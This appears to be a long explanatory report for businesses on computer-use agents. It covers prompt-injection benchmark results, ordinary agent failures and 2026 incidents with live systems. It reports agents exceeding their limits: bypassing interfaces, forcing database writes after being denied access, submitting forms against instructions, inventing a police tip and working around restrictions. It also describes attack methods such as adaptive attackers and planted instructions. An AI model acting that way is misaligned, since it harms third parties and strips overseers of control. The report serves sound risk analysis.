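Prompt injection worked far less often against the best models in late 2026 than at the start of the year, but it still worked. In Anthropic's tests of agents that control a screen, attackers succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios in February and in one of 14 in July. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with its strongest safeguards switched on. Other tests of the same model found attacks that succeeded, although some press coverage of the browser result suggested that the problem might be solved.

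### What a success rate counts

Most of the figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. A scenario is a task, such as summarizing an inbox, with a place to hide an attack and a harmful action that counts as success.

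Reports on Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February 2026, mix success rates per attempt with success rates per scenario. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against the model's screen-control agent succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The 200-attempt figures are almost certainly shares of scenarios, because they equal 11 and eight out of 14, and Anthropic's next screen-control tests had 14 scenarios. So 78.6% means that a persistent attacker eventually succeeded in most of the scenarios, not that four in five malicious invoices would take control of an agent.

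### Anthropic's tests of Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers both screen control and browser use. For screen control, Anthropic used Shade, a program from the security firm Gray Swan that adjusts its attacks based on which ones fail. Shade could refine its attacks on the same scenarios used in the test, and it had 200 attempts at each. The browser attacks came from professional red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them, with ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic chose web environments in which the agent would always see the attack.

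The results below are for models using extended thinking, which means they reason at length before acting. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The safeguards were input scans in the screen-control test and a stronger combination called auto mode in the browser test.

| Model | Screen control, safeguards off | Screen control, scans on | Browser, safeguards off | Browser, auto mode on |
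|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 | 1.46%; 4 of 14 | 0.93%; 9 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82%; 4 of 14 | 0.46%; 3 of 14 | 29.7%; 71 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

Shade took control of the screen agent in about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5, and every success came in the same scenario. The scans cut that to about seven. They made no measurable difference when the model worked without extended thinking, and they helped Opus 4.8 fairly little.

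Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both a check on incoming content and a check on the agent's actions. With auto mode on, only one of 1,290 browser attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, whereas without it attacks had succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios. Checking actions probably accounts for a large part of this improvement, but the screen-control and browser tests differ too much to show how much.

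The zero for Opus 5 is therefore largely due to auto mode. Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 without safeguards and also scored zero with them. Under auto mode, only one more attempt succeeded against Opus 5's predecessor than against Opus 5. Opus 5 itself also improved. Without safeguards, the share of successful browser attempts fell from 31.5% to 3.70%.

A perfect score in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet. Anthropic selected them, so the real rate could be higher.

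The manufacturer from the earlier sections might not have auto mode. Anthropic offers it in products that use its Chrome connectors, such as the desktop assistant Claude Cowork. If a company writes its own driver and has the agent work in a finance system's window, its setup is closer to the one in the screen-control test, in which one scenario still failed with the scans on.

### Gray Swan's benchmark

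Gray Swan also runs a test that several developers use, which allows some comparison between them. It grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, in which people tried to attack AI agents through outside content. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes helped write the paper.

The version Anthropic used has 28 newer scenarios in coding, computer use and work with other software tools. A successful attack causes irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. Gray Swan's participants wrote the attacks, and the benchmark keeps 1,130 that worked well across several models. The score is the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

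Opus 5 had the lowest rates, at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to work than 15 against Opus 5. Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, reached 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. If that affected the comparison, it favored Anthropic's competitors.

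But selecting attacks that work on many models makes a model with an unusual weakness look safer than it is, because an attack that exploits only that weakness is unlikely to be selected. The selection also disadvantages any model that participants attacked while writing their entries, which is why Anthropic says Gemini 3.1 Pro's score isn't directly comparable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from a larger version of the test, with 1,810 attacks collected in the first months of 2026. With its safeguards on, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large improvement. But Sol's rate was only 20.0% in Anthropic's version, although both tests came from Gray Swan and allowed 15 attempts. Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0% because the two tests used different sets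 of attacks.

OpenAI's internal test showed a larger improvement. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, compared with roughly a factor of three in Gray Swan's test. The measures differ because the internal one doesn't count repeated attempts. OpenAI also used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra and to run the internal test, and a model should do best against the kind of attacker it trained with.

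### The newest models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's more reserved *System Card* (2026) rates it as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test the card covers, but notes a respect in which the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions.

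For Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, figures come from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test by a company that sells AI security. PromptArmor took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and planted attacks modeled on ones its researchers had found in real products. Attacks succeeded against these models at the following rates, with 95% confidence intervals:

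| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |

PromptArmor's leaderboard also includes Grok 4.5, at 91.4%, but not yet GPT-6.2 Astra. Its ranking differs from what readers of the system cards might expect. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better than Opus 5, though the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance. Google's models did better than both. There had been little earlier evidence for judging Google's models, since VentureBeat found that, as of spring 2026, Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

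PromptArmor has a commercial reason to find high success rates, and it advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other benchmarks. Its test also covers office tasks in general, not specifically agents that click through a screen. Still, it is the only one of these comparisons that tests current models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic against the same attacks.

### Why rates from different tests don't compare

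Anthropic's browser tests did not all measure the same thing, so their results are hard to compare directly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its internal attacker, given 100 attempts per environment, succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards. By mid-2026, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against the newer Opus 4.8 without safeguards. The earlier test combined known techniques automatically, while the later one used attacks written by professionals, so the rate most likely rose because the attacks were harder to resist.

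Coding tests show a similar jump. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat, while 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's later coding test. Tests that put old and new models through the same attacks show that Claude became harder to attack in 2026, even though the headline figures, compared by date, suggest it became easier.

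The attacker's skill can matter more than the model. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the arena from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. The same model could therefore look fairly safe or very unsafe, depending on the attacker used to test it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. GPT-Red's result suggests that this is no longer a safe assumption, at least when attackers are compared by how many scenarios they can break.

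A model's ranking can also change with the type of work. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was more resistant than Sonnet 5 on screen control but far less resistant in the browser. A customer choosing a model for the invoice job would get little help from its browser score.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attackers typed instructions directly into a chat with GPT-5.6, but higher ones when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. An invoice agent mostly faces the second kind of attack, so a low failure rate in chat offers little reassurance about its safety.

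Academic tests also show that a weak agent can look safe. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao et al., 2025) ran 864 test cases in an environment that joined a virtual computer to copies of web services such as a forum and a chat program. Attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% of the time against OpenAI's Operator. Some agents tried to carry out the attacker's task in as many as 92.5% of cases but often lacked the skill to finish it. These models are long out of date, so their rates can't be applied to current ones. But current agents are much better at finishing tasks, including an attacker's, so their low attack success rates have to come from resisting attacks rather than from lack of skill.

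The academic studies of newer models are smaller. Seip and colleagues exposed a weakness in Sonnet 5 with ten hand-built attacks, but ten cases are too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

### What happens after many attempts

An attacker who fails once can send another invoice. If each attempt had the same chance *p* of success, and a failure told nothing about the next attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

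1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, *p* is 0.2% and *n* is 15, so the formula gives about 3.0%. The reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the whole difference, because even a rate of 0.15%, which would round up to 0.2%, gives 2.2%. For other results the gap is much larger:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
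| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, screen control | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the 7.1% represents one scenario out of 14.

The formula fails because the attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are easy for an attacker and others nearly impossible, and repeated attempts at a nearly impossible one add almost nothing. In the screen-control test, Shade's roughly 15 successes all came in one of the 14 scenarios, where its success rate was about 7.5%. Applying the formula to each scenario separately gives near certainty of a success in that scenario after 200 attempts and no chance in the other 13. The average across scenarios is one in 14, exactly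 as reported.

Most jobs may be safe even from a persistent attacker. But if the manufacturer's invoice job resembles the weak scenario, each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success rather than the average 0.54%, and an attacker who sends 30 invoices has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The manufacturer can't tell from the published average which kind of job it has.

### From a rate to a number of bad invoices

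Suppose that attacks on the invoice agent succeed 0.5% of the time, close to Opus 5's average for screen control without safeguards. If criminals send it 1,000 hostile invoices, the expected number of compromises is:

1,000 × 0.005 = 5

This requires only that 0.5% is the right average, not that the attempts are independent. Independence affects how much the number of successes is likely to vary. A thousand unrelated attacks would usually produce between one and ten successes, while a thousand copies of one attack might produce none, or hundreds if that attack works well on this agent.

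Most invoices aren't hostile. If the manufacturer receives 50,000 invoices a year and one in 10,000 contains an injection, the agent will encounter five attacks a year, with an expected 0.025 compromises, or about one every 40 years. A vendor with 10,000 such customers would expect 250 compromises a year. The vendor may therefore have to warn everybody about a risk that one company could reasonably accept.

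These base rates are invented, and the true ones are hard to know in advance. They could also rise quickly, because criminals will send more attacks once some of them make money. The damage from each compromise depends on what the agent's account is allowed to do.

Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life because the test attackers can practice on the exact scenarios and try many times, whereas a real criminal doesn't know how a customer has set up its agent and risks detection with each attempt. That argument is fair for the manufacturer's own finance system, but anyone can pay to use the same model and practice on an imitation of that system. Anthropic also notes that one attack on a public page or in a shared document can hit every agent that reads it, so a criminal doesn't need a high success rate against any particular company.

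The tests are too lenient for this job in one respect. Anthropic counts only malicious instructions as injections, so the tests don't cover an invoice in which only the account number has been swapped. An agent with an attack success rate of zero could still pay that invoice.

### Is prompt injection solved?

The argument that the problem may be solved rests mainly on the browser result. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited the finding of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios and described the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. That is accurate for one test but too strong as a claim about Opus 5, because the model alone failed in 11 of those scenarios and two other Claude models with auto mode also scored zero. The result also doesn't cover agents that work outside the browser.

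Anthropic itself hasn't claimed that the problem is solved. In November 2025 it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and warned that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. When it released Opus 5, it still listed preventing these attacks among its highest priorities and was still setting up a program to reward outsiders for attacking the model directly.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It compared injection to scams and social engineering, which people reduce without ever eliminating. Its results have since improved from 3.77% to 0.21%, which is consistent with that prediction. Google DeepMind similarly expected robustness to require defenses at every layer, from the model's ability to recognize an attack down to the hardware that runs it, according to The Hacker News (2025).

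David C's analysis for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre goes further by giving a reason, which is that language models don't separate commands from data. If he is right, more training will keep lowering the attack success rate but won't guarantee that every attack fails. The 2026 results can't settle this, since no number of failed attacks proves that the next one will fail. They do show that success rates can be much lower than most people expected when he wrote, even without a guarantee.

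Much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by "solved". To a security engineer, it means that a class of attack no longer works, as parameterized queries achieved for databases. Prompt injection is unsolved by that standard, and only designs that keep outside content from choosing the agent's actions come close. A business might mean that the remaining risk is small enough to accept, as it is with card fraud. The best agents may already meet that standard for jobs in which a successful attack does little damage. The risk is harder to accept when an agent can change where the manufacturer's money goes, because a criminal needs only one attack to work, and attackers could still break one screen-control scenario in 14 with Opus 5.

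## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

Even without an attacker, computer-use agents click in the wrong place, misread fields, repeat steps that already worked and sometimes do more than their users asked. On a benchmark of long computer tasks, the leading agents of late 2026 score around 70% of the available points but fully complete fewer than half of the tasks. OpenAI's newest tested agents cause far fewer unintended side effects than their predecessors. The manufacturer would still have to plan for wrong entries, because sometimes a task appears to have succeeded until someone reads the accounts and finds the mistake.

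### How ordinary failures arise

Many clicks are misplaced because the model chooses a position from a screenshot and the screen changes before the click happens. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes a hotel booking in which a promotional pop-up kept moving, and the agent clicked where the close button had been in the screenshot. Some controls are difficult even when they stay still. Microsoft lists dropdowns and date pickers among the things its agents struggle with, and Anthropic suggests having the model use keyboard shortcuts for such controls.

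Misread fields are harder to notice because the result often looks valid. A German supplier may write 1.250,00 for twelve hundred and fifty euros, and an agent that reads this as 1.25 will type an amount the form accepts. An agent can also read a value correctly and lose it later. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence for an expense claim but submitted the form with details of the daily allowance and attachments wrong. Agents often keep such details only in their running reasoning, where they can disappear over hundreds of steps.

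Another common mistake is to assume that an action worked. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes does this without checking the result. In the invoice job, a bill could go unentered because the finance system rejected the form and put the error message further down the page. The opposite mistake produces a duplicate:

1. The agent fills in the form for an invoice of $8,400 and clicks "Submit".
2. The finance system is slow that morning. It has received the entry, but the next screenshot still shows the completed form.
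3. The model concludes that the click missed and requests it again.
4. The system records a second entry, and both go into the next payment run.

Many finance systems reject a second entry with the same supplier and invoice number, which would catch this duplicate. They would miss it if the agent misread the invoice number when retyping the form.

Anthropic suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after each step, judge whether the step worked and try again if it didn't. Retrying is sensible for opening a menu, but here it could cause the duplicate. A safer instruction would be to search the finance system for the invoice number before retrying. Programs that make payments through an API can often attach a unique reference to each request so that the system ignores a repeat, but a click carries no such reference.

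An agent can also get stuck in a loop. If an action doesn't change the screen as intended, the agent may keep repeating it until it reaches the driver's limit on rounds, which is ten in Anthropic's sample code. The limit stops further expense but can leave an invoice half entered.

In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how everyday disturbances cause these failures. Despite its name, their benchmark involves no attacker. They created 3,321 tasks by adding nine kinds of disturbance to tasks from the original OSWorld. The disturbances included pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, an accidental click and a lost network connection. The best existing agent they tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2% of the undisturbed tasks and an average of 18.7% of the disturbed ones. Pop-ups, resolution changes and login requests each cut its success rate by more than half, while an accidental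 click made little difference.

When something unexpected happened, agents often treated it as a result of their own last action. Without a network connection, they kept trying. All the agents in this study were much weaker than current products, so the rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The causes are still relevant, since Microsoft also reports loops when a screen changes unpredictably.

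Ambiguous instructions can lead an agent to carry out every step correctly and still do the wrong job. "Enter all new invoices" could mean the ones that arrived since yesterday or the ones not yet in the finance system. In *OSWorld 2.0*, weaker agents submitted an incomplete visa application instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. Instructions can also change partway through. In a purchase-order task, chat messages changed the budget and the choice of vendors while the agents were working, and agents often kept following the old rules.

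This may have improved since those tests. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that asks questions when the answer could change the outcome and waits for the user on consequential decisions.

Agents also exceed a task's scope to finish it. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, *OSWorld 2.0* found agents bypassing the visible interface in about 33% of tasks. In one case, an agent repeatedly shut down the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. OpenAI saw similar behavior in a simulation of coding work. A user asked GPT-6 Astra to add fake users to a test workspace, and when it was denied access through the normal route, the model tried to create them directly in the database.

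In the invoice job, the finance system might reject an invoice because its amount exceeds the purchase order, the manufacturer's record of what it agreed to buy. The agent should leave that invoice for a clerk. If its account had permission, the agent could instead raise the amount on the purchase order or split the invoice into two that each pass the check. The run would look successful, but the agent would have bypassed the check that catches overcharging.

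### How often do agents finish the job?

As of June 2026, Microsoft reports success rates of about 80% for web tasks and 35% for desktop applications, but it doesn't name the model or describe the test tasks, so a customer can't tell whether the rates apply to its own agent. A success rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that stopped and reported a problem from one that entered the wrong amount.

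OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across email and a bank's website. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The researchers copied sites such as email and banking services onto their own servers, and in some tasks messages arrive while the agent works. Software then compares the computer's final state with a list of checkpoints, which averages about 27 per task. AI models judge some of the results that code can't check.

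*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines the benchmark's two measures. Partial accuracy is the average score over all tasks, while binary accuracy counts only tasks with a perfect score. An expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong total could earn most of the partial credit but would not count toward binary accuracy.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on only the tasks that work without internet access. Astra's score includes partial credit, so it doesn't measure the share of tasks that Astra finished. In a simulation of running time, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol took roughly 75.

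Newer scores appear on Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a public leaderboard, as of late November 2026:

| Agent | Partial score | Fully completed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular's run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI's run, offline tasks |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Not listed | OpenAI's run, offline tasks |
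| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google's run, offline tasks, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark researchers' run, June version |

Differences of a few points mean little, because the companies used different tasks, graders and settings. The gap between partial and full completion is much larger. The newer agents for which both figures are available passed every check on fewer than half of the tasks. The leaderboard has no entry yet for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

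Most invoices are far easier than these tasks. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those over 163 minutes. On the original OSWorld, where the median task takes about two minutes, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%. Typing in one clean invoice is more like the older test, while a morning of mismatched orders, missing documents and emailed corrections is closer to the newer one. But tasks that people find easy aren't always easy for agents, particularly when the screen keeps moving.

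One successful trial isn't enough to show that an agent can do a daily job. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on identical tasks and found that an agent could succeed once and then fail with nothing changed. They traced this to randomness in the runs, ambiguous instructions and differences in how the agent approached the task. If an agent has a 95% chance of processing a morning's invoices without error, and the mornings are independent, its chance of 20 error-free mornings in a row is about 36%.

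*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts. The steps matter to an accounts department because a process is harder to audit when its steps change from day to day.

### How small errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, every step must succeed, and errors are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps is:

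*p*^*n*

An agent that is 99% reliable per step therefore has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 steps. To raise that chance to 95%, it needs to be about 99.9% reliable per step, since 0.95^(1/50) is 0.99897. The table below shows the same calculation for other task lengths, including 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 318 steps |
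|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97% |

Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.9% of those tasks, which under the formula corresponds to a reliability of about 99.4% per step. The conversion is rough, but it illustrates how an agent can look almost faultless for several minutes at a time and still fail most long jobs.

The formula is too pessimistic where an agent can notice and correct its mistakes. Opening the wrong menu does no harm if the next screenshot reveals the error and the agent closes the menu. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong and the agent corrects nine in ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then end in lasting errors, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many mistakes and corrected none, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from about 60% to 95%.

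In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, each model devoted less than 7% of its activity to recovering from errors and fixing them. Sun and colleagues added a second component that recorded changes on the screen and looked for problems before the task began. Together with extra training, it raised the average success rate on disturbed tasks from 18.7% to 22.9%, a useful gain that still left most tasks unfinished.

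A check is less useful when the problem that caused the original error can also affect the check. A model that misreads a blurred 3 as an 8 may do so again when it reviews the same picture. It would do better to compare the figure with the purchase order or add up the invoice lines. Errors can also cluster. An agent that misunderstands one supplier's date format may enter all of that supplier's invoices incorrectly and the rest correctly. Some steps can't be undone, so a check made after the agent clicks "Submit" may find an error only after the payment has gone out.

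### Harmless instructions, harmful results

Most task benchmarks give credit for reaching the goal, even if the agent damages something along the way. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests for such damage with 45 tasks adapted from the original OSWorld. It keeps the harmless instructions, changes only the environment, and always leaves a safe way to finish. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, and the researchers added other browsing history that the agent should leave alone. An agent that deletes all the history fulfills the request but also destroys data the user wanted to keep.

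The researchers tested only one agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It completed all 45 tasks but caused some kind of damage in 17 of them. It did worst on tasks where the danger was overwriting or deleting something. The researchers had chosen tasks whose original versions the agent could already do, so lack of skill doesn't explain the damage.

They then had a second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, review each action before the agent took it. Harmful completions fell from 17 to 15, but safe completions stayed at 28 because the reviewer saved one task and stopped another that had been going well. The reviewer judged 79.9% of actions correctly in a separate test but had more trouble with actions from these altered tasks. Whether deleting a file is safe often depends on facts that aren't visible when the agent clicks.

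*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents OS-Blind, a larger set of 300 tasks that mixes accidents with attacks. The instructions in every task are harmless. Each agent attempted each task three times, and a task counted as harmful if any attempt caused harm, which gives higher figures than a single attempt would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 in 48.0%, while most other agents exceeded 90%.

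In 159 of the tasks, the agent met phishing pages, hostile pop-ups or other dangerous content. On the remaining 141, the rates were 62.4% for Sonnet and 40.4% for Opus, though some of those tasks involved malicious files. The 25 tasks on data leaks, such as forwarding an outsider a document that contains confidential passwords, are the closest to the invoice job. Sonnet leaked data in 92% of them and Opus in 44%.

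When the Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step. This is a poor fit for office work, where an agent may not encounter a problem, such as a password on the third page of an attachment, until later in the task.

The Claude models in both studies date from 2025, and OpenAI's newer test suggests that agents have become much more careful. The test uses realistic messaging, email, project management and sales software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Each task has a safe solution. According to OpenAI, the rate of unintended harmful outcomes fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra. The rate was 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI designed the test, however, and cautions that companies' safeguards and computer-use tools differ.

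The OpenAI system card gives somewhat different figures, 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra. The launch comparison used a simpler setup that also worked with other companies' models, which may account for the difference. The system card also covers runs in which the model received a policy stating when to ask for the user's approval:

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
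|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's, so most of Astra's improvement came from the model itself. Unauthorized transactions, the category most relevant to the manufacturer, still occurred in 4.3% of the applicable tests with the policy in place.

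OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the result doesn't mean that one payment in 23 would go wrong. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 (0.063%) with Astra and 73 with Sol. Coding and accounts work differ too much to apply Astra's rate to invoices, but it suggests that ordinary work causes far fewer problems than tests built to be difficult.

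### Why a wrong entry costs more than a failed test

Benchmarks run on virtual machines that nobody else is using and that researchers reset after each task, so an agent's errors don't carry over into the next one. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, its score drops but no money moves.

In the manufacturer's finance system, other people and programs act on an entry soon after the agent makes it. A duplicate invoice can enter a payment run that afternoon, change the cash forecast and appear in a tax return. Reversing the entry doesn't bring the money back, and the supplier may be slow to return it. Restoring the system from a backup would erase the work colleagues had done since. The OSGuard results suggest that a harmful run can still complete the requested task, so a clerk who looks only for failed jobs would miss it.

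For this reason, the agent with the higher success rate isn't always the better choice. Suppose one agent completes 80% of invoices correctly and asks for help with the rest, while another completes 98% correctly and enters the other 2% wrongly without warning. On the 50,000 invoices a year assumed earlier, the first leaves 10,000 for the clerks, who know which ones they are. The second leaves 1,000 wrong entries somewhere in the accounts. If a clerk reviews the second agent's entries as drafts before payment, it may save a great deal of work, but if its entries release payments directly, the manufacturer might discover some of the errors only when a supplier complains.

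## What has happened when agents reached live systems?

In 2026 AI agents sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, deleted a real company's records and broke into an Australian government data portal. All these agents belonged to Anthropic or OpenAI, which were running them in tests or internal work, not in a customer's business. Only the agent that sent the tip, which was filling in a web form, was doing anything like the manufacturer's invoice job. The police and the Australian government learned what had happened from the developers almost three months later.

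### A false tip to the police

Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, one of the pages was on a site where the Philadelphia police ask the public for information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form, saying it might know something about one of the cases. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", though the page gave no description of a suspect.

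The model had broad access to public websites and a short list of prohibitions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the company had banned it from making purchases, logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Most people given that list would still have known not to invent a witness to a murder. The manufacturer could easily leave a similar gap. If it forbade its agent to make payments or delete records, the agent could still use the portal to tell a supplier that a disputed bill was correct.

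The tip went to spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police then located the tip in their records and called the delay "unacceptable". The practical harm was small, but a more convincing tip that avoided the spam folder could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

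Of the year's incidents, this is the closest to computer use because the agent worked on ordinary web pages. Fortune doesn't say whether the model worked from screenshots or through a browser tool.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 along with other cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
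- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in a tool that fetches web pages

The first and last groups involve server commands and a fetching tool, so they are poor evidence about agents that control a screen. The form submissions are more relevant. In another of these cases, a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website, but it submitted them. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. These may be the same forms, but Anthropic did not name the agencies.

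For the manufacturer, a model that submits a form too early is a more direct warning than the murder tip. To run the invoice job cautiously, the manufacturer could have the agent fill in the finance system's form and leave the "Submit" button to a clerk. But the government forms show that an instruction alone may not stop the agent from clicking it.

Anthropic attributes most of the behavior to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency, briefed the White House and began changing how it trains Claude. The White House responded that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models.

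Seven weeks after making computer use generally available to customers, Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The two decisions are compatible because a developer's evaluations can include unreleased models and run without the safeguards in its products. But a customer whose agent works on live websites should ask whether its own monitoring would have caught the tip, since Anthropic's took more than two months to do so.

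### Simulated tests on the real internet

The October cases were mild compared with four that Anthropic had analyzed in September. In those, Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides information on a target machine and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. The scenario and the target were fictional. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The testing firm was Irregular, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Anthropic blamed the connection on a "misunderstanding."

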